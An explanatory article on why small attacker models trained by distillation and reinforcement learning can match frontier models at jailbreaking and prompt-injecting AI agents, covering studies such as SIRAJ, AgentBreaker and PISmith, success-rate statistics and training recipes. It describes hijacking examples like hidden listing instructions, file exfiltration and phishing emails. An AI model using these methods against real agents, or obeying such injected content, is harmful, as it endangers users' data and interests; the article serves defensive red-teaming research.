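# Why small specialized attacker models can outperform frontier models at finding failures

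## What it means for a small attacker model to beat a frontier model

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose, with its owner's agreement, to find its failures before somebody hostile does. In AI, people did this work by hand at first and many still do, but a growing share of it falls to language models: one model writes the attacks, and software sends them to the system under test and counts the failures. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, were the first to do this at scale, and drew tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot of 280 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

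In 2025 and 2026, several research groups reported that small models trained specifically to make other models fail matched or beat much larger general models at this task, at a small fraction of the cost. "Small" means up to about 30 billion parameters, few enough for one organisation to run the model on its own hardware. The most important comparisons are with frontier models, the most capable general models available at the time of a study. A frontier model knows more and reasons better than a small one, so it is not obvious why it should be worse at making another model fail. Explaining the result requires knowing what the small model did better, which differs from paper to paper.

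### Attacker, target and judge

Nearly all of these studies run the same loop. An attacker model writes an input meant to make another AI system fail. The target, which some papers call the victim or defender, responds. A judge then decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge may be another language model, a classifier, or a few lines of code that look for, say, a social security number in the output. Then the attacker tries again, with or without a record of what the target did last time, depending on the set-up. The software that passes the inputs along and keeps the record is called the harness.

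An attacker's record of its earlier attempts matters a good deal. In *GPT-Red*, a paper on an attacker model that OpenAI built for its own use, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared one attacker making independent attempts with the same attacker building each attempt on the last. With the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it could build on earlier attempts, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew.

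The attacker matters even more. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent (a language model that can act through tools) running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Against the same agent, the strongest new attack, which human testers developed specifically for that model, worked 81% of the time. A low success rate can therefore mean a robust target or a weak attacker, and a developer needs a strong attacker to tell which.

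### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and agents

Most attacks aim at one of two kinds of failure. People confuse the two so often that the software developer Willison (2024) wrote a post explaining that they are different.

In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse. A harmless example would be a reader who disguises a question to get the murderer's name from a chatbot that a publisher trained never to reveal the endings of its detective novels. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content the model reads, and the user is harmed. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes the problem to AI products now taking in content from the internet and other sources, whereas early chat systems held a conversation between one person and one AI. In an example OpenAI gives, a user asks an AI to research apartments, and one listing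 contains hidden instructions to pick it regardless of what the user wants. If the attack works, the user gets a worse apartment and may never learn why.

Wallace and colleagues also count a user's attempt to override a developer's instructions as prompt injection. They call this "direct" injection, which makes the apartment listing an "indirect" one. Research on agents is mostly about the indirect kind, which CAISI also calls agent hijacking. Indirect injection works because an agent usually receives its trusted instructions and outside data as a single input, with no firm boundary between them.

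When a chatbot fails, it produces bad text, but an agent can also send that text to someone or run it as a program. CAISI added several such failures to a public test suite, including running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. Its testers could often induce all of these.

An agent can also reach the same bad outcome by many routes. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent may leak a password because its user asked it to or because a malicious website did, and that it may do so through different chains of tool calls. The paper's test generator produced cases with about 28 distinct chains for each pairing of an agent with a category of harm, compared with about 6 in an existing fixed benchmark. No fixed list of attacks covers these routes well. People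 can find attacks by hand. In a public competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and hijacked every model at least once. But a developer cannot hold a competition for every new version of every agent, which is why there is interest in automating the search.

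### How a model becomes an attacker

The simplest automated attacker is a prompted one, which is a general model instructed to attack without changing its weights (parameters). All other kinds involve training.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce output like the examples it is shown. For an attacker, the examples are attacks that worked. Perez and colleagues had a model that had not been fine-tuned write half a million questions, found that 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, and fine-tuned the model on such questions. The method needs successful attacks to start with, and it teaches the model to imitate them.

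Distillation takes training examples from a stronger model. A large "teacher" model attacks some targets, the researchers keep the attacks that worked, and a small "student" model trains on them. Zhou and colleagues used the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B as the student. About 1,950 successful attacks, each paired with a summary of the teacher's reasoning, were enough for this stage. The method produces no training examples if the teacher refuses to attack.

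Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no examples. The attacker makes its own attempts, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In a common version, the attacker writes a group of attempts at the same case and the procedure compares them, so the attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Some researchers replace the all-or-nothing score with a graded one. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) gave a low reward for output that contained no usable attack, a slightly higher one for a well-formed attack that failed, and a high one for success. Perez and colleagues used RL to raise their attacker's success rate from 3.7% to over 40%. Many recent attackers are trained first by imitation and then with RL.

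### Counting successes

Attackers are usually scored by attack success rate (ASR), the share of either attacks or test cases that the judge counts as successful. A test case pairs a situation with a goal, such as getting a shopping agent to change a delivery address, and an attack is a single attempt at that goal. When the attacker gets several attempts per case, researchers report ASR@k, the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

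If every case offered the same chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, all k attempts would fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so ASR@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter attacker that succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. By this formula, ten attempts should succeed on 1 − 0.817^10, or about 87%, of the cases, but the measured ASR@10 was 45.0%.

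So some cases were far harder than others. If the attacker had a 41% chance per attempt on 45% of the cases and no chance on the rest, ASR@1 would be about 18% and ASR@10 just under 45%, matching both figures. The real distribution is no doubt messier, but the attacker failed all ten attempts on more than half of the cases. CAISI found the same thing on a small scale. Its testers repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have risen to practically 100%. The five tasks also differed in what was at stake, but an ASR counts sending a harmless email to a stranger the same as stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

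Which cases are hard depends on the attacker. One attacker might always succeed on the same fifth of cases and fail on the rest, while another has an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt at any case. The first leads 20% to 10% on ASR@1, the success rate with one attempt per case, but the second leads 65% to 20% on ASR@10, which allows ten. Which one is better depends on how many attempts the tester plans to make.

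Comparisons between attacks given different numbers of tries are therefore worth very little, but researchers publish them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a well-known example in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, while the second had one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The researchers also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to an older Meta model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had a reported success rate of 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

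Attack success rates with the same label can measure different things. Yin and colleagues' ten attempts are separate draws from the attacker. In Zhou and colleagues' ASR@3, the attacker sees how its earlier attempts failed, and the score includes only cases that the agent refused at first. Neither choice is wrong, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Four meanings of "outperforms"

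A claim that a small attacker outperforms a frontier model can mean several things. The simplest is that the small attacker succeeds more often in the same number of attempts. That comparison is fair only if both attackers have the same cases, the same judge and the same access to earlier failures.

Beating a frontier model can also mean getting more successes per dollar, which depends heavily on whether training is counted. *AutoPI* (2026), which proposes a rival method that needs no training, estimates that Yin and colleagues' attacker uses about 1.8 GPU-seconds per attempt (a GPU-second is one second of work by one graphics processor). Including about 78 GPU-hours of training raises the figure to at least 4.7, which implies that the training is spread over roughly 97,000 attempts. For a company that needs only 1,000 attempts, training would add about 280 GPU-seconds to each. All these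 figures are per attempt, so calculating successes per dollar also requires the attacker's success rate.

A small attacker may also score higher because the larger model refuses. Developers train most frontier models to decline harmful requests, and a request to write an attack looks like one. A refusal counts as a failed attack, though it reveals little about how well the larger model could write attacks. Laboratories can avoid refusals by using a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse, as Wallace and colleagues did for the attacker in their test of repeated queries. Outsiders seldom have that option, so the small model's willingness to write attacks gives it a real advantage for them.

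Finally, a small attacker may beat a frontier model only on tasks like those it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues grouped their test agents by similarity to the training agents. Their small attacker fell behind DeepSeek-R1 in only one group, the agents whose tools were all absent from training. It still did 18.7 percentage points better there than the same small model before training, so some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar tools.

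An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. A company tests two agents, one for a web shop and one for a dental clinic, with 100 cases each and one attempt per case. The small attacker was trained on web shops.

| | Small attacker | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on 100 shop cases | 60 | 36 |
| Successes on 100 clinic cases | 20 | 30 |
| Refusals to attack | 0 | 80 (40 on each agent) |
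| Running cost of all 200 attempts | $2 | $100 |
| Cost of training | $1,000 | none |

Either model can truthfully be said to win, depending on the measure. With equal attempts, the small attacker succeeded 80 times and the frontier model 66. But the frontier model refused 80 times, and when it did write an attack, it succeeded 55% of the time, against 40% for the small attacker. Excluding refusals, the two tied at 60% on the shop, and the frontier model led by 50% to 20% on the clinic. (This assumes that the refused cases were no harder than the others, which would need checking in real data.) The frontier model led on the clinic even when its refusals were counted as failures. Each of its successes cost about $1.50. The small attacker's successes cost 2.5 cents each if training is free, or about $12.50 each if this one test has to pay for the training. With training included, the small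 attacker becomes cheaper per success from the ninth run of the test onward.

### What the small attacker is up against

Which of these claims a paper can support depends on its baseline, meaning the model or method it compares its attacker with. The most common baseline is the same small model before training. Padmakumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by RL and found it consistently better at attacking than the untrained Qwen3-8B, including on goals absent from its training. They argue, perhaps rightly, that the untrained model is a strong baseline because they gave it detailed instructions. The comparison shows that the training worked, but not that the trained model beats a frontier model, because they didn't test a frontier model as an attacker.

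Other papers compare training methods with each other. Yin and colleagues report 45.0%, compared with 0% for two earlier RL methods on the same target. This is a big advance in training attackers, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Terra, or any other frontier model, would have done as the attacker with good instructions and ten attempts.

To test whether a small attacker beats a frontier model, researchers have to compare it with a prompted frontier model, and clean comparisons are harder to find than the headlines suggest. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with a prompted GPT-5.5, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios. But OpenAI does not present GPT-Red as a small model, and trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest RL runs. The result is good evidence that specialised training beats prompting, but it doesn't test the effect of size. Zhou and colleagues compared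 an 8-billion-parameter attacker with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. However, DeepSeek-R1 was hardly at the frontier by October 2025, and the same experiments used the newer GPT-5 only as a target.

In their study, much of the small attacker's lead also depended on the instructions given to the larger model. The small attacker beat DeepSeek-R1 by 6.0 percentage points on average. When the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to reason in the same four steps they had trained the small model to use, the lead shrank to 0.5 points, or about one test case per target.

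## Training a small attacker on successful attacks by other models

Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker, mostly by distillation from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and reported that it matched its teacher. In 2026, two NVIDIA researchers applied the same basic method to a 30-billion-parameter model and reported that it exploited agents more often than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Distilled models are usually worse than their teachers, so we should ask how a distilled attacker could be as good or better, and whether these two really were.

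### From attack records to training examples

Distillation first requires targets for the teacher model to attack. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 assemble 200 agents from simulated tools for tasks such as email and travel, then write 9,600 test cases for them. Each case contained a user's instruction, the content the agent would encounter while following it, and a harmful outcome as the attack's goal.

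DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote the cases to make an agent running on GPT-5-mini fail. Its instructions included the original case, a list of strategies from earlier papers (such as adding urgency) and a record of everything the agent had done so far. It reasoned about the problem and wrote a new version of the case, and a judge scored the result. If the attack failed, DeepSeek-R1 tried again, up to three attempts in all.

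A full attack record therefore holds what the attacker knew, how it reasoned, what it wrote, what the agent did and what the judge decided. To turn the records into training data, the researchers discarded the attempts that failed. They split each success into an input, meaning everything the attacker had seen beforehand, and an output, meaning its reasoning and its attack. Fine-tuning then makes the recorded output more probable given the input, one token at a time. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

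The training data still includes failed attempts. All 1,950 examples begin with a case that the agent refused in its original form, and 864 also contain at least one failed rewrite. These failures appear in the student's input, but it is trained to write only the successful attack that follows. It can therefore learn how to respond to a refusal as well as how to open an attack.

### How a student could pass its teacher

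The best argument that a student model will do well is that it copies only the teacher's successes. Suppose a teacher attacks a case in two styles, equally often. One style works 60% of the time and the other 20%, so the teacher succeeds 40% of the time, and three quarters of its successes use the better style. A student that copied this mix perfectly would outperform the teacher using only the teacher's own styles, succeeding 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% of the time.

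More generally, let s be the probability that a given attack works. The teacher's success rate is E[s], the average of s over the attacks it might write for a case. The perfect copyist's rate is E[s²]/E[s], which equals E[s] + Var(s)/E[s]. The gain therefore depends on how much s varies among the teacher's attacks. If every attack were equally likely to work, only luck would separate the successes from the failures, and discarding the failures would gain nothing.

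That calculation applies to one case at a time. Across cases, keeping only successes also biases the training data towards easy targets, because cases the teacher never cracks contribute no examples. Using several teachers can help. If one teacher cracks half the cases and another cracks the other half, a student trained on both sets of successes could in principle crack them all.

Another argument is that much of the difference between a weak attacker and a strong one is knowing the format of the task. A general model may understand persuasion and software well enough but waste attempts by drifting from the goal or repeating an approach that just failed. A few thousand worked examples can fix these mistakes without teaching it much about security.

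A specialist attacker can be small only if the attack task, in the form the student receives it, is easy enough for a small model. People argue that it can be small because it doesn't need abilities that are useless for hijacking a shopping agent, such as writing sonnets or explaining tax law. This is partly right, but fine-tuning doesn't remove a small model's unrelated abilities to make room for attacks.

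A small attacker model imitates its teacher model's attacks imperfectly. It outperforms the teacher only if training only on successful attacks improves it more than errors in imitation weaken it.

### What the 8-billion-parameter student learned

Zhou and colleagues trained several versions of their student, which lets us check some of these arguments. The table shows ASR@3 on the cases that the agent initially refused, averaged over five targets: agents running on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, plus versions of the last two with extra instructions to put safety first. The "four steps" are to understand the case, work out why earlier attempts failed, choose strategies and plan how to apply them.

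| Attacker | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 25.4% |
| Small model, untrained, told to reason in four steps | 30.6% |
| Student trained on attacks without any reasoning | 36.4% |
| Student trained on DeepSeek-R1's ordinary reasoning | 37.9% |
| Student trained on ordinary reasoning that GPT-5 rewrote into four steps | 40.7% |
| Student trained on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning when told to use four steps | 46.1% |
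| Student trained on summaries of that four-step reasoning | 48.1% |
| The same student after added RL | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ordinary instructions | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, told to reason in four steps | 50.7% |

The best student scored 48.1% after imitation training alone, beating DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary instructions on all five targets. Its training attacks came from DeepSeek-R1 with the four-step instructions, which scored 50.7% and beat the student on all five targets. The student matched this teacher only after RL, and its final lead of half a point comes entirely from the two agents with safety instructions.

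So copying only successful attacks did not make this student better than its teacher. Leaving out the failures may have made up for some of the performance the student lost in copying, but measuring that would require a student trained on both successes and failures, which Zhou and colleagues did not include in their comparison.

The format argument has more support, but the format explains only part of the improvement. Telling the untrained small model to reason in four steps added 5.2 points, imitation then added 17.5, and RL added another 3.1. The same instructions helped DeepSeek-R1 about as much, adding 5.5 points.

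The student evidently learned the content of the attacks as well as their layout. When GPT-5 rewrote DeepSeek-R1's ordinary reasoning into the four steps, a student trained on the result scored 40.7%, 7.4 points below the student trained on reasoning that had followed the steps from the start. Both sets of examples had the same layout, but the plans and attacks in the rewritten set came from a teacher with poorer instructions.

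Including the teacher's reasoning in the training data mattered even more. A student trained on the same teacher's attacks without the reasoning scored only 36.4%, almost 12 points below the best imitator. Some of that loss probably arose simply because a model trained to give only answers stops reasoning before it writes. The untrained small model also attacked worse when the researchers turned its reasoning off.

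The student did best with short reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning strayed from the four steps more than 40% of the time even when told to follow them, while the summary it wrote afterwards followed them 98.6% of the time. Training examples built on the summaries averaged about 1,480 tokens, compared with 4,980 for those with ordinary reasoning. The finished attacker also wrote less. Averaged over the three agents without extra safety instructions, it wrote about 3,200 tokens per case, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 10,400 with ordinary instructions and 8,900 with the four steps. The small model therefore takes less compute per case, both because it has fewer parameters and because it writes about a third as much.

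The scores exclude the many cases that agents failed without any attack. The GPT-5-mini agent did the harmful thing in about half of the original cases. With those included, the untrained small model scores 62.9% on this agent and the finished attacker 74.7%, a much less impressive gap for the same attacks. The student did a little better than its teacher when the harmful instruction was in content the agent read (48.9% versus 46.5%) and a little worse when it came from the user (57.6% versus 59.9%), but these differences are too small to support strong conclusions.

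*Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a student model of about 110 million parameters that outperformed its teacher, a Llama model. The student jailbroke a 2023 version of GPT-4 in 63.0% of cases, compared with 54.5% for the teacher. This result is weak evidence about current agents because all four models attacked in that comparison were superseded long ago.

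### What was left for the small model to do

Zhou and colleagues gave much of the work to other models, which makes it easier to believe that a specialist can be small. GPT-5 decided which harms to look for and wrote the original cases. The small model only had to rewrite a case it was given, using a menu of known strategies, and was told not to change the intended harm or the chain of tool calls.

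The wide coverage of their test cases therefore comes from GPT-5. For each pairing of an agent with a category of harm, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 list six specific harms and then write five cases for each, showing it the cases it had already written so that it wouldn't repeat them. This produced about 28 distinct chains of tool calls per pairing, compared with about 16 from writing each of the 30 cases independently, without listing harms first. The improvement would have been the same with any attacker.

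The generated set's advantage over the existing fixed benchmark came mostly from being able to produce more cases on demand, which is useful but isn't the same as better variety per case. The generated set had 1,920 cases and the benchmark had 429. When the researchers randomly cut their set to 429 cases, its count fell to 6.6 chains, compared with the benchmark's 5.8. The counts are of chains GPT-5 expected. In a check of successful attacks against the GPT-5-mini agent, the agent carried out the whole expected chain 63.5% of the time.

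### AgentBreaker

NVIDIA's AgentBreaker gave the small model more to do. Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. In *Postcards From Las Vegas*, Plaskett (2026) singled it out as "real AI/ML data science" at an event where most of the AI talks were about using existing tools. AgentBreaker first asks an agent what tools it has and how their use is restricted. It then looks for a weakness, writes an attack, reads the reply, and adapts until the attack works or it runs out of attempts.

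A student model needs complete records of that sequence to imitate it, but no collection of such records existed. Lanyado and Cohen first attacked a handful of real agents and had a language model write variations on the records of successful attacks. The variations looked like the originals and were useless for training.

Setting up thousands of real agents was impractical, so the researchers simulated them with language models. An attacker has access only to its target's replies, so a language model can simulate an HR assistant without being connected to any HR system, as long as its replies are plausible. The researchers created 500 profiles of agents for IT, HR, finance and personal assistance, with two to ten tools each. They combined every profile with three reply styles and three security levels to make 4,500 mock agents, and used one of four open-weight models (models anyone can download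 and run) to simulate each one.

Nine mock agents shared each profile, so many of the 4,500 agents must have been near-duplicates. The researchers converted each agent into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar agents, and used the distances between embeddings to choose the 1,000 agents that covered the widest range. Attacks on these agents produced about 5,000 training examples.

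When the targets are faked, a mock agent may report that it ran a command that real software would have rejected, and the student then learns an attack that works only on simulated targets. The judge is the main protection against this. The researchers had to correct their judge to check for real effects after it counted a harmless printout as an exploit.

The student was Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, an open-weight NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active per token. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They trained about 6 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model, in less than an hour on a single DGX, NVIDIA's server for AI work. Such a small change probably taught the model how to use what it already knew about software more than it taught it anything new about security,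 which fits the format argument.

Each attacker's score was its exploit success rate, the share of an agent's vulnerable tools that the attacker verifiably exploited, averaged over 30 victim agents.

| Attacker | Exploit success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.2% |
| AgentBreaker, final version | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4% |
| AgentBreaker, first version | 59.6% |
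| Nemotron, untrained | 52.4% |

The final version outperformed two of the three frontier models and came within 2.1 points of the third, Opus 4.5. Before training, the model already reached about 77% of Opus 4.5's rate. The harness must have contributed to that, since it splits the job into stages and feeds the target's replies back to the attacker. Training then closed 13.7 points of the remaining 15.8-point gap.

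The first version used almost only one style of attack and sometimes stalled when it should have adapted. Its training data also included refusals by the attacking models. For the second round, Lanyado and Cohen used many different open-weight models as attackers, added a panel of models to critique each plan before the attack, and removed the refusals. For the reasons given above, all three changes should help. A mix of teachers gives the student more successes to choose from and more styles to copy, and criticism improves the teachers' plans. But Lanyado and Cohen made the changes together, so we can't tell which of them produced the extra 6.5 points. If the panel also reviews plans when AgentBreaker is in use, part of the gain comes from the panel rather than the trained weights.

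AgentBreaker's comparison includes the untrained student and three frontier models, but none of the open-weight models whose attacks the student learned from, so it also doesn't show that a student can outperform its teachers. It does suggest that a small student with open-weight teachers can compete with frontier models that weren't among its teachers. That is arguably more useful to somebody without access to a frontier model that will generate attacks.

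### How far to trust the ranking

AgentBreaker led GPT-5.2 by 3.0 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5.7, but the sample was only 30 victims. If each victim were a single pass-or-fail trial, the standard error on AgentBreaker's score would be √(0.661 × 0.339 / 30), or about 9 points, and the standard error on the difference between two attackers would be about 12.

That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. Each victim had several tools, which makes the averages less noisy, and if all the attackers faced the same victims, comparing them victim by victim would remove some of the remaining noise. The test covered 50 scenarios at two levels of security. Treating these as 100 independent trials, which is generous, lowers the standard error to 4.7 points on one score and just under 7 on a difference. The gain over the untrained model is then about two standard errors, so the training probably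 worked. The order of the top four is still unclear. The final score may also be too high, because the researchers measured the first version on 30 victims too, and anything they learned from its failures there would fit those victims better than new ones.

The figures come from an attendee's notes on the talk, collected as *Black Hat USA 2026*, and earlier notices of the same talk differ slightly. *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026), a preview published a week before the conference, called the model WASP-OS and listed GPT-4o among the models it could match. *Black Hat USA 2026 Signals Agent Exploitation Has Become Its Own Infrastructure* (Hayes, 2026), a thin news item from a few days later, gave its exploit success rate as 56%. The speakers and the subtitle are the same, so this is almost certainly one project under two names. The 56% may describe an earlier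 model, since it falls between the scores of the untrained Nemotron and the first version. It may also come from testing on different victims, in which case the choice of victims could matter more than any of the differences between the top models in the table.

### Attacks that no teacher found

A student trained only by imitation never sees an attack that all its teachers failed to find, but it can still apply a technique learned on one case to another. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, every attack in the training data was against GPT-5-mini, yet the student did about as well relative to its teacher against GPT-5 and o4-mini as it did against GPT-5-mini. All three are OpenAI models, so this is a fairly modest test of transfer. The trained attacker also kept finding new successes against GPT-5 when it had more than three attempts per case, though its training never allowed more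 than three, and it gained more from the extra attempts than DeepSeek-R1 did with ordinary instructions.

The small attacker did worse than DeepSeek-R1 on the agents with entirely new tools, which suggests that it found unfamiliar tools harder. DeepSeek-R1 had no special practice with any of the tools, so it had no advantage from practice to lose when the tools were new. The result rests on only four agents, but it is what one would expect if part of the small attacker's skill is knowing what works on particular tools, and DeepSeek-R1's broader knowledge helps more when that skill doesn't apply.

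Training on a wider range of agents is the natural remedy, and Lanyado and Cohen may have been attempting this with their 1,000 deliberately dissimilar mock agents. Whether it worked depends on how similar the 30 victims' tools were to those in the training data. A company with unusual internal tools would want to see the 66.1% broken down by that similarity before expecting a similar result on its own agents.

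## Training a small attacker by reinforcement learning against its target

An attacker that learns by imitation needs another model to have found attacks first. Reinforcement learning (RL) removes that requirement, so the attacker can discover weaknesses that no teacher model had found. But the attacker has to succeed occasionally before it has learned anything, and an untrained small attacker almost never succeeds against the most robust frontier models. Most recent progress has come from getting around this problem.

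### How the target's responses change the attacker

Most of these attackers learn through some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that researchers also use to teach models mathematics. Each of the K attacks in a group, all on the same test case, earns a reward of 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The procedure then works out each attack's advantage, meaning how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

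A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r_i is the reward for attack i, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attacks with positive advantages more likely and attacks with negative advantages less likely.

Dividing by σ gives rare outcomes more weight. If one attack in a group of 15 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.7, while each of the 14 failures gets about −0.27. If 14 succeed, each success gets about 0.27 and the one failure gets about −3.7.

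The full quantity that training minimises is

L = −(1/K) Σ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − c, 1 + c) A_i) + β D_KL

where ρ_i is the attack's probability under the updated attacker divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. The "clip" function keeps this ratio between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c at 0.2, a common setting, an update gains nothing from making a successful attack more than 20% likelier in one step. D_KL measures how far the attacker has drifted from the original model, and β sets how heavily training penalises the drift. After each update the attacker writes fresh groups and the cycle repeats. All this requires only the target's replies, so it works on models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface.

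The method gives every token in an attack the same advantage, so it can't reward or penalize tokens separately. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) reports a side effect. The attacker had to label its reasoning and its message so that the harness could tell them apart. During RL, the share of outputs without proper labels rose from almost none to more than 70%, probably because training lowered the probability of every token in failed attempts, including the labels. The researchers fixed this by leaving the labels in failed attempts out of the update.

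### Why practice can beat general ability

Which attacks work on a particular target depends on how its developers trained it. A frontier model knows far more about software and persuasion than a 4-billion-parameter model, but this general knowledge is little help in predicting which attacks will work, especially if the target came out last month. The attacker has to find out by querying the target. A prompted attacker holds the results in its context (the text it is currently working from) and usually loses them when it moves on to the next case. Reinforcement learning stores them in the attacker's weights, where they help with every later case.

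Suppose only one of ten attack styles works on a given target, but it always works. An attacker that starts afresh on each case and tries the styles in random order needs 5.5 attempts per case on average, or 5,500 for 1,000 cases. An attacker that learned the right style in training needs one attempt per case, or 1,000 in total.

With a good harness, a prompted attacker can record in a note which style worked. That should be enough when the lesson fits in a note. Training the attacker's weights has a clearer advantage when success depends on wording that is hard to describe, or when the lesson comes from thousands of results, too many to fit in any context.

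Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker by RL and compared it with three search methods that started afresh on each case. In these methods, the same model without the RL training wrote attacks and revised them based on the results. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection. The search methods used between 44 and 114 queries per case and succeeded on 11% to 21% of cases. The trained attacker succeeded in 87% of single attempts.

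Training took 15,000 queries, with ten passes through a set of 100 cases and 15 attempts at each case per pass. Testing on 1,700 cases with ten attempts each took another 17,000. The search method that used the fewest queries needed 74,460 for the same 1,700 cases. At ten attempts per case, the trained attacker uses fewer queries than that search method after about 440 cases, even counting the training.

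Search did much better against weaker targets. On an undefended 4-billion-parameter model, the most compute-intensive search method succeeded on 99% of cases, compared with 92% for a single attempt by the trained attacker. The comparison also uses a small model to do the searching, and a frontier model would surely search better. It does show that training helps a small model more than search does against a strong defence.

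*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether storing results in weights helps. A 7-billion-parameter attacker got 120 attempts at jailbreaking a target on each of 200 harmful requests. The procedure updated a small set of added weights after each round of attempts and reset them before the next request. The average success rate over four targets and three ways of writing attacks was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% when the same attackers made 120 independent attempts with frozen weights. On one target, the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match the updated attacker's success rate.

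Two methods that put the feedback in the attacker's context did far worse, averaging about 14% and 15%. This attacker would have done better without seeing its earlier failures. Wallace and colleagues found the opposite with a helpful-only OpenAI model. Small models may be bad at learning from their context, in which case weight updates let them use feedback that a frontier model can use by reading it.

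Updating during the attack also helped an attacker already trained with RL, raising its average from about 61% to 79%. But the method is sensitive to its settings. When Hu and colleagues changed one setting at a time in a configuration that scored 66%, every change lowered the score to between 46% and 56%, compared with 49% for the frozen attacker. One of those changes replaced their own advantage formula with GRPO's ordinary one. Their formula puts most of the weight on the very best attempts because a single success is enough to break a request.

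### The cold-start problem

A group in which every attack fails teaches the attacker nothing, because every advantage is then zero. The same happens when every attack succeeds. If a single attack on a case succeeds with probability s, all K attacks fail with probability (1 − s)^K and all succeed with probability s^K. The chance that the group contains both outcomes, and so teaches the attacker something, is therefore

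1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

| Success rate per attack (s) | Useful groups, K = 8 | Useful groups, K = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14% |
| 5% | 34% | 54% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |

When s is small, the formula gives roughly K × s. Doubling the group size then doubles the share of useful groups, but it also doubles the number of queries, so larger groups don't reduce the number of queries needed to get the first successes. The distribution of successes across cases also matters, because an attacker that always succeeds on half of its cases and never on the rest has a 50% success rate but no useful groups to learn from.

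A few successes can also harm training. GRPO makes the phrasings that happened to work more likely, so the attacker narrows its output towards them and stops exploring before it finds anything that works widely. Plain GRPO failed this way against Meta-SecAlign-8B, ending with an average single-attempt success rate of 5%.

PISmith makes two main changes to GRPO. First, it replaces the penalty for moving away from the original model with a bonus for varied output, because the original model is a poor attacker and there is no reason to stay close to it. The bonus is strongest when almost no attacks succeed, and it switches off once the output is varied enough, since otherwise the attacker would drift into gibberish. Second, PISmith multiplies the advantage of successful attacks by up to five when successes are rare. If one attack in a group of 15 succeeds, its advantage rises from 3.7 to almost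 17.

The success rate was 87% with both changes, 57% with only the bonus, and 9% with only the multiplier. This makes sense because the multiplier has no effect until exploration finds a success.

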